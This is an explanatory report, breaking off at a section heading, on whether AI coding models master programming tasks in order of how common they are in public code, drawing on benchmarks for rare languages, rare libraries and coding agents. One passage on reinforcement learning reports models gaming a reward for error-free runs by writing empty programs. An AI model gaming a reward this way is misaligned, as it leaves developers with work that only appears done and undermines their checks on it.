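# How training data frequency shapes which programming tasks AI automates first

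## What it means for a programming task to be common

Large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, learned to program mainly from code that people had put on the internet. Web pages, Python scripts and the same few beginners' exercises are extremely common in that code, while control software for one factory's machines, or code for training a new AI model across thousands of chips, hardly appears. Many people therefore predict that AI will automate programming tasks roughly in order of how common they are in public code, with rare, specialised work coming last. This prediction matters for AI research engineering, the work of writing, running and improving the code and experiments used to build AI models, because much of that work is rare in public code and automating it would speed up AI development.

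Whether the forecast is right depends partly on what "common" means, and on how a model gets from public code to working programs.

### From public code to a working model

Developers begin by collecting code. The largest open collection is *The Stack v3*, released in 2026 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. It covers 224 million repositories (folders of files that each make up a project) from GitHub, the main site where programmers publish their work. For the training version, Hugging Face removed code under restrictive licences, machine-generated files and near-copies, which left about 4.9 trillion tokens (words, fragments of words or symbols) in 713 languages.

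During pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then shifts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. This happens trillions of times. Each occurrence of a pattern causes a small shift, whether or not the code is correct or important. Frequency should therefore matter, because a pattern that occurs a million times causes a million shifts, while one that occurs three times causes only three.

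After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably do what a user asks. In post-training, developers first show it chosen requests with good answers. Then they let it attempt tasks, score the attempts automatically and strengthen whatever led to success, a method called reinforcement learning. For code, the scorer is usually a set of tests that run the program and compare its output with the correct one. Public code seldom includes this process of trial and repair. *The Stack v3*, for instance, holds one snapshot of each project without its history, so the failed attempts, error messages and repairs are mostly missing. Post-training gives the model practice at this process, and developers can produce more of that practice for any task they can score, even if the task is rare on GitHub.

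Researchers disagree about how much ability this practice adds. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of a pre-trained model's answer can bring its reasoning close to that of the version with reinforcement learning, which suggests that much of the ability was already there. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that, for small models learning chess, how well pre-training had gone predicted performance after reinforcement learning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found a larger role for post-training in experiments on artificial reasoning tasks. A new context needed only minimal exposure in pre-training for reinforcement learning to reliably carry the skill over to it. So post-training seems to need some earlier exposure to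 build on, though perhaps only a little. How little would be enough for a large commercial coding model is unknown.

### How uneven public code is

Raihan, Newman and Zampieri (2026) give the best count of code by language in *A Taxonomy of Programming Languages for Code Generation*. They merged seven open code collections, removed exact duplicates, identified each file's language from its extension and counted tokens.

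| Tier | Languages | Share of all tokens | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | 74.6% | Python, JavaScript, Java, C#, C++ |
| Medium | 49 | 19.0% | SQL, Go, Kotlin, Rust, R |
| Low | 122 | 5.5% | Prolog, Fortran, Julia, OCaml |
| Scarce | 463 | 1.0% | Ada, COBOL, Awk |

Python accounts for 20.2% of the tokens. The shares are more reliable than the absolute numbers, because the total of 7.63 trillion tokens is well above the sum of the seven collections' own reported sizes. The bottom of the ranking is also a little odd, since it counts "Python traceback", a kind of error report, as a language. But the distribution clearly has a long tail, meaning that a few languages appear very often and a great many each appear rarely. Researchers therefore distinguish between high-resource languages, with abundant public code, low-resource languages, with limited code, and no-resource languages,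 with almost none.

### Six things that can be common or rare

Programming language is only one level at which to count how common a task is. COBOL is rare in public code, so every COBOL task is rare in one sense, even one as simple as adding up a column of figures.

Libraries within a language vary just as much in how common they are. A library is a package of ready-made functions that other programs call. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, counted 99,317 distinct library functions in a single collection of Java projects, a few used constantly and most rarely. Repositories also differ. The web framework Django is public, and programmers have discussed, copied and explained it for two decades, whereas a company's internal payroll system contributes nothing to the training data.

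A task can also be common because the exact problem appears often in training data. "Print the numbers from 1 to 100, but replace multiples of three with a word" is a stock interview question, and its solution appears many times in public code. If a test contains such a problem, a good score may reflect memory. Researchers call the presence of test problems or their solutions in training data "contamination". A problem can also be new while the method for solving it is common. Nobody may ever have published the slope of the line through two particular points, but textbooks and programs that calculate slopes are everywhere. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) tested this difference on two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It estimated how much each of 5 million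 pre-training documents had contributed to particular answers. For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model. For simple mathematical questions, it almost never did. Instead, the influential documents showed how to do that sort of calculation, often in code, and a document that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others.

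At the last level, some kinds of job are more common than others. Zhou and colleagues report that 6 of 113 types of weakness account for almost half of the security repairs in 1,560 open-source projects. The other 107 types can still be important, since they include 14 of the 25 weaknesses that a 2022 ranking listed as most dangerous.

A task is often common at one of these levels and rare at another. A sorting exercise in an obscure language combines a very common idea with a rare language, while a new method for training neural networks may implement an unpublished idea in ordinary Python with popular libraries. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says that models are poor at code that has never been written before, he could mean that the repository, the exact problem or the idea is new, and each reading leads to a different forecast.

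### Why GitHub counts are only a proxy

People usually estimate how common a programming task is by counting repositories or files on GitHub. Outsiders cannot count the training data of the strongest models because the companies behind them do not publish it. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that the training data is also unpublished for many models whose weights are free to download.

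Open datasets show how far a count can move before any training starts. In the data that Lozhkov and colleagues used for their own largest model, JavaScript has the most files of any programming language, 66.9 million. In *SWHForest* (2026), a release built on a filtered collection called Stack-Edu, Java leads with 17.4 million and JavaScript comes fourth. Raihan and colleagues, counting tokens, put Python first. R, a language for statistics, is the most extreme case I know of such a shift

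## Nine programming languages, from Python to MoonBit

A fair comparison between programming languages needs the same problems in each. Otherwise a model may score lower in Fortran only because the Fortran problems are harder. Cassano and colleagues made such comparisons practical in 2023 with MultiPL-E. They took HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, each with a description, the first line of a function and some tests, and wrote a translator of about 500 lines for each target language. The translator converts the first line and the tests, and the model writes the rest of the function. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues write in *Agnostics* (2025) that these problems are now too easy for the strongest models. Some later benchmarks use programming contest problems instead. *Multi-LCB*, for example, adapts recent ones from Python to eleven other languages.

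Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, extended this kind of comparison to languages with almost no public code. They combined 154 HumanEval problems with 355 from MBPP, another set of short exercises, and 227 harder ones from McEval, a benchmark that covers 40 languages. This gave them 736 problems, each in nine languages. Seven of the languages are established, but Gleam and MoonBit are so new that little code existed in them when developers collected the models' training data. ChatGPT drafted the Gleam and MoonBit versions, and the researchers corrected them by hand, making major repairs to the tests. The creator of Gleam checked 50 of the problems and mostly suggested stylistic improvements.

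Four models attempted every problem ten times in every language: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, and the 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Coder and Qwen 3. The measure was pass@1, the share of problems for which a model's first attempt passes the tests.

### Ranking the languages

Average pass@1 was 79% in the high-resource languages (Python and Java), 62% in the low-resource languages (R, Lua, Haskell, Julia and Racket) and 9% in the no-resource languages (Gleam and MoonBit). Even the 9% overstates ability in Gleam and MoonBit, because the easier sets include exercises such as adding two numbers. On the hard set, scores ranged from 59% to 89% in the high-resource languages, from 27% to 84% in the low-resource ones and from 0% to 1% in the no-resource ones.

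These averages fit the frequency explanation, the view that AI automates tasks in order of their frequency in training data. A stricter test is whether the individual languages also fall in the predicted order. The table ranks them by number of public GitHub repositories in July 2025 and by o3-mini's score on the hard set.

| Language | Repositories | Rank | o3-mini, hard set | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
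|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 1 | 88.9% | 1 | 0 |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 2 | 86.4% | 2 | 0 |
| R | 981,000 | 3 | 80.1% | 4 | 1 |
| Lua | 517,000 | 4 | 69.1% | 6 | 4 |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 5 | 84.0% | 3 | 4 |
| Julia | 81,000 | 6 | 73.2% | 5 | 1 |
| Racket | 22,200 | 7 | 52.1% | 7 | 0 |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 8 | 0.2% | 9 | 1 |
| MoonBit | 400 | 9 | 1.1% | 8 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* languages, it equals 1 minus six times the sum of the squared differences, divided by *n*(*n*² − 1). Here the squared differences add up to 12, so the correlation is

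1 − (6 × 12) / (9 × 80) = 1 − 72/720 = 0.90.

Now take only the five low-resource languages and rank them afresh from 1 to 5. R is first by repositories and second by score, Lua second and fourth, Haskell third and first, Julia fourth and third, and Racket last on both. The squared differences add up to 10, which gives

1 − (6 × 10) / (5 × 24) = 1 − 60/120 = 0.50.

Most of the 0.90 correlation comes from the wide gaps between the three groups, so it supports the frequency explanation less strongly than it appears to. If the languages kept their groups but fell into a random order inside each one, the correlation would still average 0.82. The 0.50 correlation is weak evidence, since 27 of the 120 possible orders of five languages would give a correlation at least as high. It also depends entirely on Racket, and without it the correlation among the other four is exactly 0. The other models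 give mixed results on the same hard problems, with a five-language correlation of 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for each of the Qwen models. A repository count therefore predicts a language's group fairly reliably, but its position within the group much less reliably.

From Python to Julia, the number of repositories falls by a factor of 265 and o3-mini's score falls by 16 points. From Racket to Gleam, the number falls by a factor of 8 and the score by 52 points. The second drop looks steeper partly because the count includes repositories created after the models' training data ends. Only 560 Gleam repositories and 7 MoonBit repositories existed before March 2024, the latest known training cutoff among these models. Even so, there seems to be a threshold above which more public code helps only a little.

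### Lua, R and Haskell

R has almost twice as many repositories as Lua, yet Lua scores were higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and problem set. The exception is o3-mini on the hard set, the column used in the table. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua benefits from its resemblance to Python. That would fit the transfer explanation, that AI automates a rare task early if its parts resemble common ones, but they did not test the idea. A simpler possibility is that Lua has more code than R despite having fewer repositories. Lua makes up 0.53% of the data in The Stack v2, the open code collection behind StarCoder 2, and R makes up 0.35%, according to Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues. By that measure, the frequency explanation predicts Lua's higher scores.

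Haskell is harder to explain by either count. It has fewer than a third of Lua's repositories, but o3-mini solved 84% of the hard problems in it, only 5 points below Python. GPT-4o solved 54%, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32% and Qwen 3 27%. The amount of public Haskell code was much the same for all four models, so the gap must come from something else, perhaps the size of the models, the unpublished part of their training data, or the practice they received in post-training. The ability to reason at length before answering can't fully explain it, because Qwen 3 can do this too. Giagnorio and colleagues give no reason for the gap, and OpenAI has not published what o3-mini was trained on.

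### Why Gleam and MoonBit programs fail

A program can fail because it has a syntax error and never runs, or because it runs and does the wrong thing. Syntax errors typically caused fewer than 10% of the failures in the seven established languages, except in Java, where they caused about 30% of a small number of failures. In Gleam and MoonBit they caused most failures, about two-thirds for GPT-4o and up to 90% for o3-mini in Gleam.

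This suggests that the models lacked MoonBit's notation more than the ability to solve the problem. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for the volume of a cube. The MoonBit version already contains the function's first line, so the model only has to write an instruction that returns the side length multiplied by itself twice. That instruction looks the same in Java and many other languages, so models could get it right without knowing any MoonBit. Longer solutions need loops, lists and conditions, where notation borrowed from other languages fails.

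Still, a syntax error can hide other mistakes in a program. When Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained a small model to write OCaml, a functional language with little public code, the share of programs with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%. The share with flawed logic rose from 18% to 25%, because more programs now parsed and their logic errors could be detected.

### Teaching a model a new language

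Giagnorio and colleagues then tried to teach the models Gleam and MoonBit, beginning with methods that change only the prompt.

They first added examples to the prompt. For each problem, a search program picked the five most similar functions from a collection of public Gleam or MoonBit code. GPT-4o's score on the Gleam version of HumanEval rose from 7.6% to 15.5%. On the hard set, its score rose only from 1.0% to 1.2% in Gleam, but from 0.9% to 8.1% in MoonBit.

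Next they tried the languages' official documentation. A helper model planned a solution without reference to any language, turned each step into a question, such as how to sort a list, and summarised the passages that best answered it. In most cases this worked slightly less well than examples, which also cut grammar errors by 15%, compared with 9% for documentation. To test how far prompting could go, the researchers also compiled a short manual of every feature these problems needed. With it, Qwen 2.5 Coder solved 1.8% of the hard problems in Gleam and 6.6% in MoonBit.

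Methods that change the model itself did much better. Fine-tuning trains the model on functions paired with descriptions. Only functions that have a description can be used, which left 3.6 million tokens of Gleam and half a million of MoonBit. Further pre-training doesn't need these pairs, so the model can learn from whole files and documentation, which provided 28.3 million tokens of Gleam and 13.7 million of MoonBit.

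Further pre-training has a drawback, because it can damage a model's ability to follow instructions. The researchers therefore applied it to the base version of each model, the version that exists before the developer trains it to follow instructions. That left them with a model that knew MoonBit but made a poor assistant. To repair this, they subtracted the base model's parameters from those of the developer's own instruction-following version and added the difference to their MoonBit model:

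new model = base model trained further on MoonBit + (instruction-following model − base model).

This works only if all the versions have the same size and architecture. It needs no training, and an ordinary processor can do the subtraction. The following table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 Coder on the hard set.

| Method | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 1.3% | 5.8% |
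| Retrieved documentation | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Further pre-training | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Further pre-training plus the difference | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The 32.6% in the last row is still less than half of the model's 70.6% in Python, but it is about what the ordinary version of the same model scored in Haskell (31.6%) and Racket (33.0%). The MoonBit code came from 262 repositories, while Haskell has about 590 times as many and Racket about 85 times as many. The MoonBit text amounts to about one part in 360,000 of *The Stack v3*. If ability grew in proportion to frequency, so little text could not have produced this score. The model evidently learned most of what it needed from other languages.

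MoonBit may be an easy case, since its function headers look like Rust and its designers set out to make it convenient for language models. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (Kier, Giagnorio and colleagues, 2026) covers a less familiar language, Pharo, which descends from the 1970s language Smalltalk. Pharo has about 2,000 public repositories, against 26 million for Python by the same February 2026 count. Its conditions and loops are messages that a program sends to an object, rather than part of the grammar, so patterns learned from Python help less. The researchers gave models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters further pre-training and then fine-tuning on Pharo code. These small specialised models were more accurate than general models over 60 times their size at filling in missing stretches of existing programs, which is easier than writing a whole function.

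### Learning from practice

A model can also learn a rare language by writing programs in it and finding out which ones work. MultiPL-T, published by Cassano and colleagues in 2024, was an early version. A model translated Python functions into a rarer language, making up to 100 attempts at each. The researchers kept the translations that passed the tests and trained models on them, which improved the models in five low-resource languages. About 30% of the functions yielded a working translation. The method fails if the model almost never produces a working translation, so Giagnorio and colleagues could not apply it to Gleam and MoonBit. It also needs a separate program to translate the tests into each language.

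Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues got rid of the translated tests. Their problems ask for a complete program that reads input and prints an answer, so the same checker can grade a solution in any language by comparing its output with the correct answer. Adding a language takes a few lines of instructions for installing it and running a program. They then used reinforcement learning to train the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 on 5,369 contest problems, separately for each of five languages. On different contest problems, its score rose from 11% to 23% in Lua, from 10% to 22% in Julia, from 10% to 15% in R, from 1% to 7% in OCaml and from 0% to 15% in Fortran.

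The Fortran result is the most informative because the model began with almost no correct answers to reinforce. Before this training, it solved 0.09% of the Fortran practice problems. During training, the researchers put a list of common Fortran mistakes at the top of each prompt, which raised the success rate a little and gave the model enough correct answers to learn from. They removed the list for the final test. Alibaba had very probably already trained the model on all the public Fortran code, so the gain came from practice that a machine could score. This supports the checkability explanation, the view that AI automates a task early if a machine can easily tell success from failure.

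The method depends on choosing the right check, though. When the researchers also rewarded programs for running without an error, models were very likely to exploit the reward, for instance by writing empty programs. The method did not help two smaller models, perhaps because the contest problems were too hard for them. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026), which studies small models writing Julia and a cloud-programming language called Ballerina, reports that reinforcement learning stalls when a model makes so many grammar errors that it rarely earns a reward. Models may therefore need further pre-training on a language as new as MoonBit before reinforcement learning.

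In *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision*, Yuki, Zeng and colleagues (2026) extended the practice to 25 languages at once. Running programs in that many languages throughout training is slow and error-prone, so they ran a large batch of translations beforehand, trained a second model to predict which ones would pass their tests, and used its predictions as the reward. A 4-billion-parameter model improved at translating code by 13% on average and by 21% in moderately popular languages.

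### Newer models in rare languages

All four models in the nine-language comparison date from 2024 and 2025. They had to write each function in one go, without running it. By late 2026, developers mostly use coding agents, models that can edit files, run programs and react to the results over many steps.

*DatalogBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference this makes in Datalog, a specialised language for logical queries. A Datalog program is a list of rules instead of a list of steps. A program that finds every town a driver can reach might have two rules. The first states that a town is reachable if a road leads directly to it, and the second that a town is reachable if a road leads to it from another reachable town. The computer applies the rules until it finds no new towns. The researchers collected 136 problems and tested two strong 2026 models on them, with and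 without tools.

| Model | Written in one go | As a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.2% | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.2% | 86.8% |

When the models had only one try, the compiler rejected an average of 35 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 136 programs and about 20 of Claude Opus 5's. The rejected programs typically used a helper relation that they had never declared. As agents, the models got up to four tries, and after each one they saw either the compiler's error message or some of the rows that their program got wrong on a sample input. Rejected programs fell to 0.3 per run for both models. Programs that ran but gave wrong answers fell much less, from 28.7 to 22.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 29 to 17 for Claude Opus 5. Most of the remaining errors were in problems that need rules that refer to themselves, like the one about neighbouring towns.

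These models made the same kind of mistake in Datalog that the older ones made in Gleam, but they could now correct it within a few tries using compiler feedback. They still had difficulty with the logic of the problem. The agents also had file and command-line tools, and Li and colleagues could not separate the effect of the tools from that of the feedback. Sharma (2026) found in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* that agents adapt to much stranger languages in similar ways.

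Short lessons in a prompt also seem to help models more than they used to. In *aoc 2025 llm benchmark rescript*, Thomas gave ten models the first five days of Advent of Code, a yearly set of programming puzzles, to solve in ReScript, a small language that compiles to JavaScript. One model finished without help, two finished when Thomas added a warning and allowed more time, and seven finished with a prompt that explained the language's grammar, types and standard functions. Yet every model finished the same puzzles in Elm, in *aoc 2025 llm benchmark elm*. Thomas describes Elm as the most niche language in the series, so a language's popularity is a poor guide to whether models can write it. These are small, informal tests on a personal blog, and the models in the Elm test started from a working template.

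### Whole repositories

Professional programmers mostly change existing projects and seldom write isolated functions. Researchers test whether an AI agent can do this by giving it a project with a known bug and running tests that fail until it fixes the bug. The best-known benchmark of this kind, SWE-bench, uses only Python projects. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) lists successors that cover other languages, including Multi-SWE-bench with seven and SWE-PolyBench with four.

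Three sets of results allow comparisons between languages. *SWE-Trail* (2026) gives the share of 300 bugs that a model fixed after training on records of agents at work. *RepoLaunch* (2026) gives similar results for several commercial models, of which GPT-5.5 scored highest overall. *LoLBench* (2026) sets longer tasks in large systems. Agents rarely finish these tasks, so the average share of required tests that 28 agents passed is more useful than the completion rate.

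| Language | *SWE-Trail* model | GPT-5.5 in *RepoLaunch* | Average agent in *LoLBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | not included | not included | 31.7% |
| Java | 72.9% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| JavaScript | 71.0% | 47.5% (with TypeScript) | not included |
| TypeScript | 61.1% | 47.5% (with JavaScript) | 21.7% |
| C and C++ | 68.9% and 69.4% | 34.8% | 48.5% |
| Rust | 75.2% | 28.1% | 46.3% |
| Go | 37.3% | 34.7% | 13.5% |

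The languages rank differently in each column. Rust is the best language for the *SWE-Trail* model and the worst for GPT-5.5. Java is GPT-5.5's best language but the worst for the average agent in *LoLBench*, where C, C++ and Rust all rank above Python. Only Go does poorly in every column, although it has far more public code than any low-resource language. More training examples in a language did not reliably bring larger gains either. *SWE-Trail* collected its training records from 300 bugs, of which three were in C and none in Ruby. Yet its model beat the comparison model by 12 points in C, the largest gain in any language, and did slightly better in Ruby. Each language had only 12 to 44 test problems, and the 12-point gain in C amounts to fewer than four extra bugs fixed.

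These results do not prove that a language's popularity is irrelevant. The bugs differ from one language to the next, so each column partly measures how difficult the chosen projects are. Giagnorio and colleagues kept to short functions because they would otherwise have needed equivalent bugs in nine languages. Nearly all the languages in these benchmarks also have plenty of public code, and the nine-language comparison found only small differences among such languages. There is very little evidence on rare languages. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), which asks agents to build a complete project from a written description and an empty folder, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 15 of 17 projects, but nine of the 17 are in Python and only one is in Zig, a young alternative to C.

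## Common and rare libraries inside one language

Models failed in Gleam and MoonBit mostly because they had not learned the grammar. A rare Python library uses ordinary Python grammar, so a model only has to learn its function names, their arguments and which functions work together. If models still do worse with rare libraries in a language they have learned well, frequency matters for more than grammar.

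### The first systematic study

Zhou and colleagues, who counted the Java functions and security weaknesses described earlier, were also the first to test systematically whether code models do worse on rare items. In one task, models used a description and the first lines of a Java method to predict which library functions the rest of the method would call. In the other two, they revised code in response to a reviewer's comment and named the type of weakness that a security repair fixed.

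For each task, the researchers ranked the test examples by how often their functions, edits or weakness types occurred in the dataset, and called one half common and the other half rare. An answer may contain several functions, so they measured its rarity by dividing one by each function's number of occurrences and adding up the results. For example, `String.copyValueOf` occurs 47 times and adds 1/47, while `System.arraycopy` occurs 6,205 times and adds 1/6,205. A single rare function is therefore usually enough to put an answer in the rare half.

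Every model did better on the common half, by between 30% and 254%. The summary of the study puts this as models doing up to 254% "worse" on rare items, which can't be literally true, since no score can fall by more than 100%. The percentage is the gap divided by the rare score. In the revision task, a model called CodeBERT produced exactly the right code for 17.7% of the common examples and 5.0% of the rare ones:

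(17.7 − 5.0) / 5.0 = 254%.

The fall in the revision score is 72% when measured from the common score. At the other end of the range, the best model at predicting functions scored 52.0% with common libraries and 40.0% with rare ones, a gap equal to 30% of the rare score. The two gaps are almost equal in percentage points, 12.7 for revision and 12.0 for function prediction, so the wide range mostly reflects how low the revision scores were.

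These were small models from the early 2020s, and the researchers counted occurrences in each task's own dataset, not in pre-training data. Giving more weight in training to difficult examples, which tend to be the rare ones, lowered scores on both tasks that involved writing code.

### Rare cloud functions

Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, counted occurrences in The Stack v2, which is much closer to models' actual pre-training data. Their benchmark, CloudAPIBench, has 622 short Python tasks, each requiring one function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. Given the setup code and a comment describing the task, the model writes the call. The call is valid if the function exists and the arguments fit its definition.

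GPT-4o wrote valid calls for 94% of functions with more than 100 occurrences, 79% of those with 11 to 100, and 39% of those with 10 or fewer. The other eleven models all did worse, and their scores varied much less on the most common functions (79% to 90%) than on those with 11 to 100 occurrences (23% to 70%). A strong model therefore seems to need only a few dozen examples of a function to call it fairly reliably, while a weak one needs more. This threshold is similar to the one in the comparison of languages, but it applies to single functions.

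### How a model invents a function

This likely happens because a model has to write some name wherever a function name belongs. If it has rarely seen the right one, it follows the naming habits of more common code and can produce a plausible name that doesn't exist. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) found a model importing `OpenAIGym` from OpenAI's Python library. OpenAI did release a toolkit called Gym, but it was a separate package.

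The same habit affects arguments. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, tested models on ndonnx, a recent library for calculating with arrays of numbers. One model called its `where` function with one argument, although the prompt stated that the function takes three. NumPy, a far more common array library, has a `where` function that accepts one. The model also passed an ordinary array to ndonnx's `multiply`, which NumPy would allow and ndonnx does not. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss whether NumPy influenced these mistakes, but a programmer who knew only NumPy might make both.

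Models can also replace a rare function with a common one that exists. In the 2023 study, a model that should have called `String.copyValueOf` chose the standard way to create a string, which is about a hundred times as frequent in the dataset. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) found that successive GPT models invented far fewer functions, and that most errors across models were now calls to real functions from the right library that did the wrong thing.

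### What documentation and error messages repair

Documentation can supply a function's name and arguments when the model never learned them. When Jain and colleagues gave a small model a description of the right function, its share of valid calls rose only from 42% to 53%. When they gave it the list of arguments instead, the share rose to 87%.

In practice, a search program often finds the wrong page. Jain and colleagues simulated a search that found the right page half the time. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's calls that were valid.

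| Method | Common functions | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |
| Documentation for every call | 54.6% | 53.3% | 47.9% |
| Documentation only when in doubt | 94.2% | 82.0% | 55.4% |

Giving the model documentation for every call lowered its score on common functions by 39 points, because it followed irrelevant pages instead of using what it already knew. In the last row, the model first wrote a call from memory. The system then looked up documentation only if the function did not exist or if the model had given any part of its name a probability below 0.8. It looked up documentation for 3% of the common functions and 51% of the rare ones.

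A type checker does a similar job in ordinary programming by comparing each call with the library's definitions before anything runs, so it can report an invented function or a missing argument at once. Running the code can reveal more. When the model passed an ordinary array to ndonnx, the error message gave the rule the model had broken, that at least one input must be an ndonnx array. *Learning from Execution* (2026) argues that a model learns more about an unfamiliar library from such messages, together with programs that worked, than from documentation it rereads each time. Neither check helps when the model calls a real function that does the wrong thing, so the result must also be tested.

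How much documentation helps without such feedback depends on what it contains. In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four less common Python libraries and found that retrieved documentation improved results by 83% to 220%, with code examples contributing most. But the documentation included the example from which the researchers made each task, so these figures are an upper limit. Zhang and colleagues supplied accurate specifications of every function a problem needed, but no worked solutions. On a recent library for programming graphics chips, DeepSeek-V3's pass@1 rose only from 30% to 39%.

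Training helped more, as it did in Gleam and MoonBit. Zhang and colleagues had models write practice problems for a library, first on single functions and then on combinations of them. They discarded solutions that did not run or failed automatically written tests, and trained the models on the rest. This raised scores by 14 to 32 points. A company could do the same for a private library that never appears in public code, if a machine can run it.

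### Libraries that change

A popular library can still contain rare functions, because each new version adds some and alters others. Old calls stay in public code for years. Majdoub and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to write a program that answers questions about a PDF using LangChain, a very popular framework for building AI applications. Three of the program's import lines were out of date because the components had moved to other parts of the library. The researchers also examined 100 files that other models had written with LangChain and similar frameworks, and found import errors in 84. Of the 228 errors, 93 were imports from the wrong location and only 28 were imports of something that does not exist.

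Cipollone and colleagues measured the effect in PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three of the most widely used Python libraries. They tracked functions through 29 versions and compared unchanged functions with those that developers had added, removed or altered. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on the changing functions, and the gap was widest for the newest versions. Giving the models a description of the function, without its name, raised scores by 10 to 20 points. Stating which version the project used did not help, probably because training data mixes code from every version and rarely labels it. Larger models in the same family scored higher overall, but their scores fell at the same rate from older versions to newer ones.

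If models make these errors because they remember older versions of functions, they should find altered functions harder to use than new ones. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested this with 270 changes made after their models' training data ended. When the models got only a short description of the change, 43% of the programs that tried to use the updated function ran. Full documentation raised this to 66%, and asking the model to reason and then check its own code added another 11 points. With documentation, 58% of the programs ran for altered functions and about 64% for new ones. One model, CodeLlama-13B, accounts for nearly all of that difference, so this is weak evidence that remembering the old version causes the errors. The eleven models are also old, since the study included only models whose training data ended before December 2023.

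Majdoub and colleagues built a system that reads the current documentation, compiles the program and corrects what fails. Across five models, including GPT-5, it removed between 38% and 55% of these library errors.

### Agents that can read the library

A coding agent can usually open an installed library's source code and find the exact definition of any function, which ought to make the library's frequency in the training data matter much less. *ADK Arena* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 five minutes to build a working program with each of 51 frameworks for AI agents, and let them read the documentation and source, run the program and repair it. The success rate was 63% for the 26 most downloaded frameworks and 51% for the other 25. That is a modest difference, given that the frameworks range from LangChain to ones few programmers have heard of. Taking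 away the reference material also made little difference. The share of programs that really used the framework stayed between 28% and 40% whether the agent had documentation, source code or neither.

Models can do better on rare libraries than on common ones. In *AgentLTL* (2026), three open models with tools were right 52% of the time on niche repositories and 24% of the time on well-known ones. Well-known libraries contain more functions, which makes the right one harder to find.

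Agents are still bad at finding library functions they don't already know. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 242 problems in which they have a library's source and documentation and must write as little code of their own as possible. With minimal instructions, GPT-5.6 Luna never opened the library in 24% of its attempts. Those attempts all involved well-known libraries such as pandas, and it mostly wrote the calls from memory. When agents did search, they mostly looked for function names they already expected, and fewer than a fifth of their searches shared a word with the task. As a result, 36% of the functions in the experts' solutions never appeared in anything Luna read. Detailed instructions to study the library first cut this to 5%, but Luna's programs were still much longer than the experts'.

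Frequency still matters because it influences what an agent looks up. It matters even earlier if the agent also picks the library. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models tend to pick from a few dozen familiar libraries. Agents may also read little reference material in everyday work. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) examined 557 real coding sessions and found that only 1.3% of the agents' interactions with documentation involved descriptions of a library's functions. The true share is probably higher, because their data leave out websites and comments inside source files.

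Cipollone and colleagues point out that an agent looks something up only when it notices a gap in its knowledge. An outdated call that still runs produces no error, so the agent has no reason to check it. An agent can also conclude too early that a library lacks a feature. In one problem, Luna had to use Tantivy, a search library that can reduce words to their stems so that a search for "run" also finds "running". At its lowest effort setting, Luna searched the source for "Stemmer" but read only the first 100 lines of results, which cut off the relevant part. It concluded that the feature did not exist and scored 0. All six attempts at higher effort found the feature and scored between 79 and 96.

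## The same 80 problems in esoteric languages, with and without tools

An agent using a rare Python library still has the advantage of writing in Python, which it loses in an esoteric programming language. Programmers invent these languages as jokes, puzzles or experiments, hardly anyone uses them, and most look nothing like ordinary code. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave models the same 80 problems in Python and in five esoteric languages, so that only the language differed. Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave the problems to coding agents. Both studies tested GPT-5.4. In Whitespace, one of the five languages, it solved none of the problems in the first study and all 80 in the second.

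### The languages and the problems

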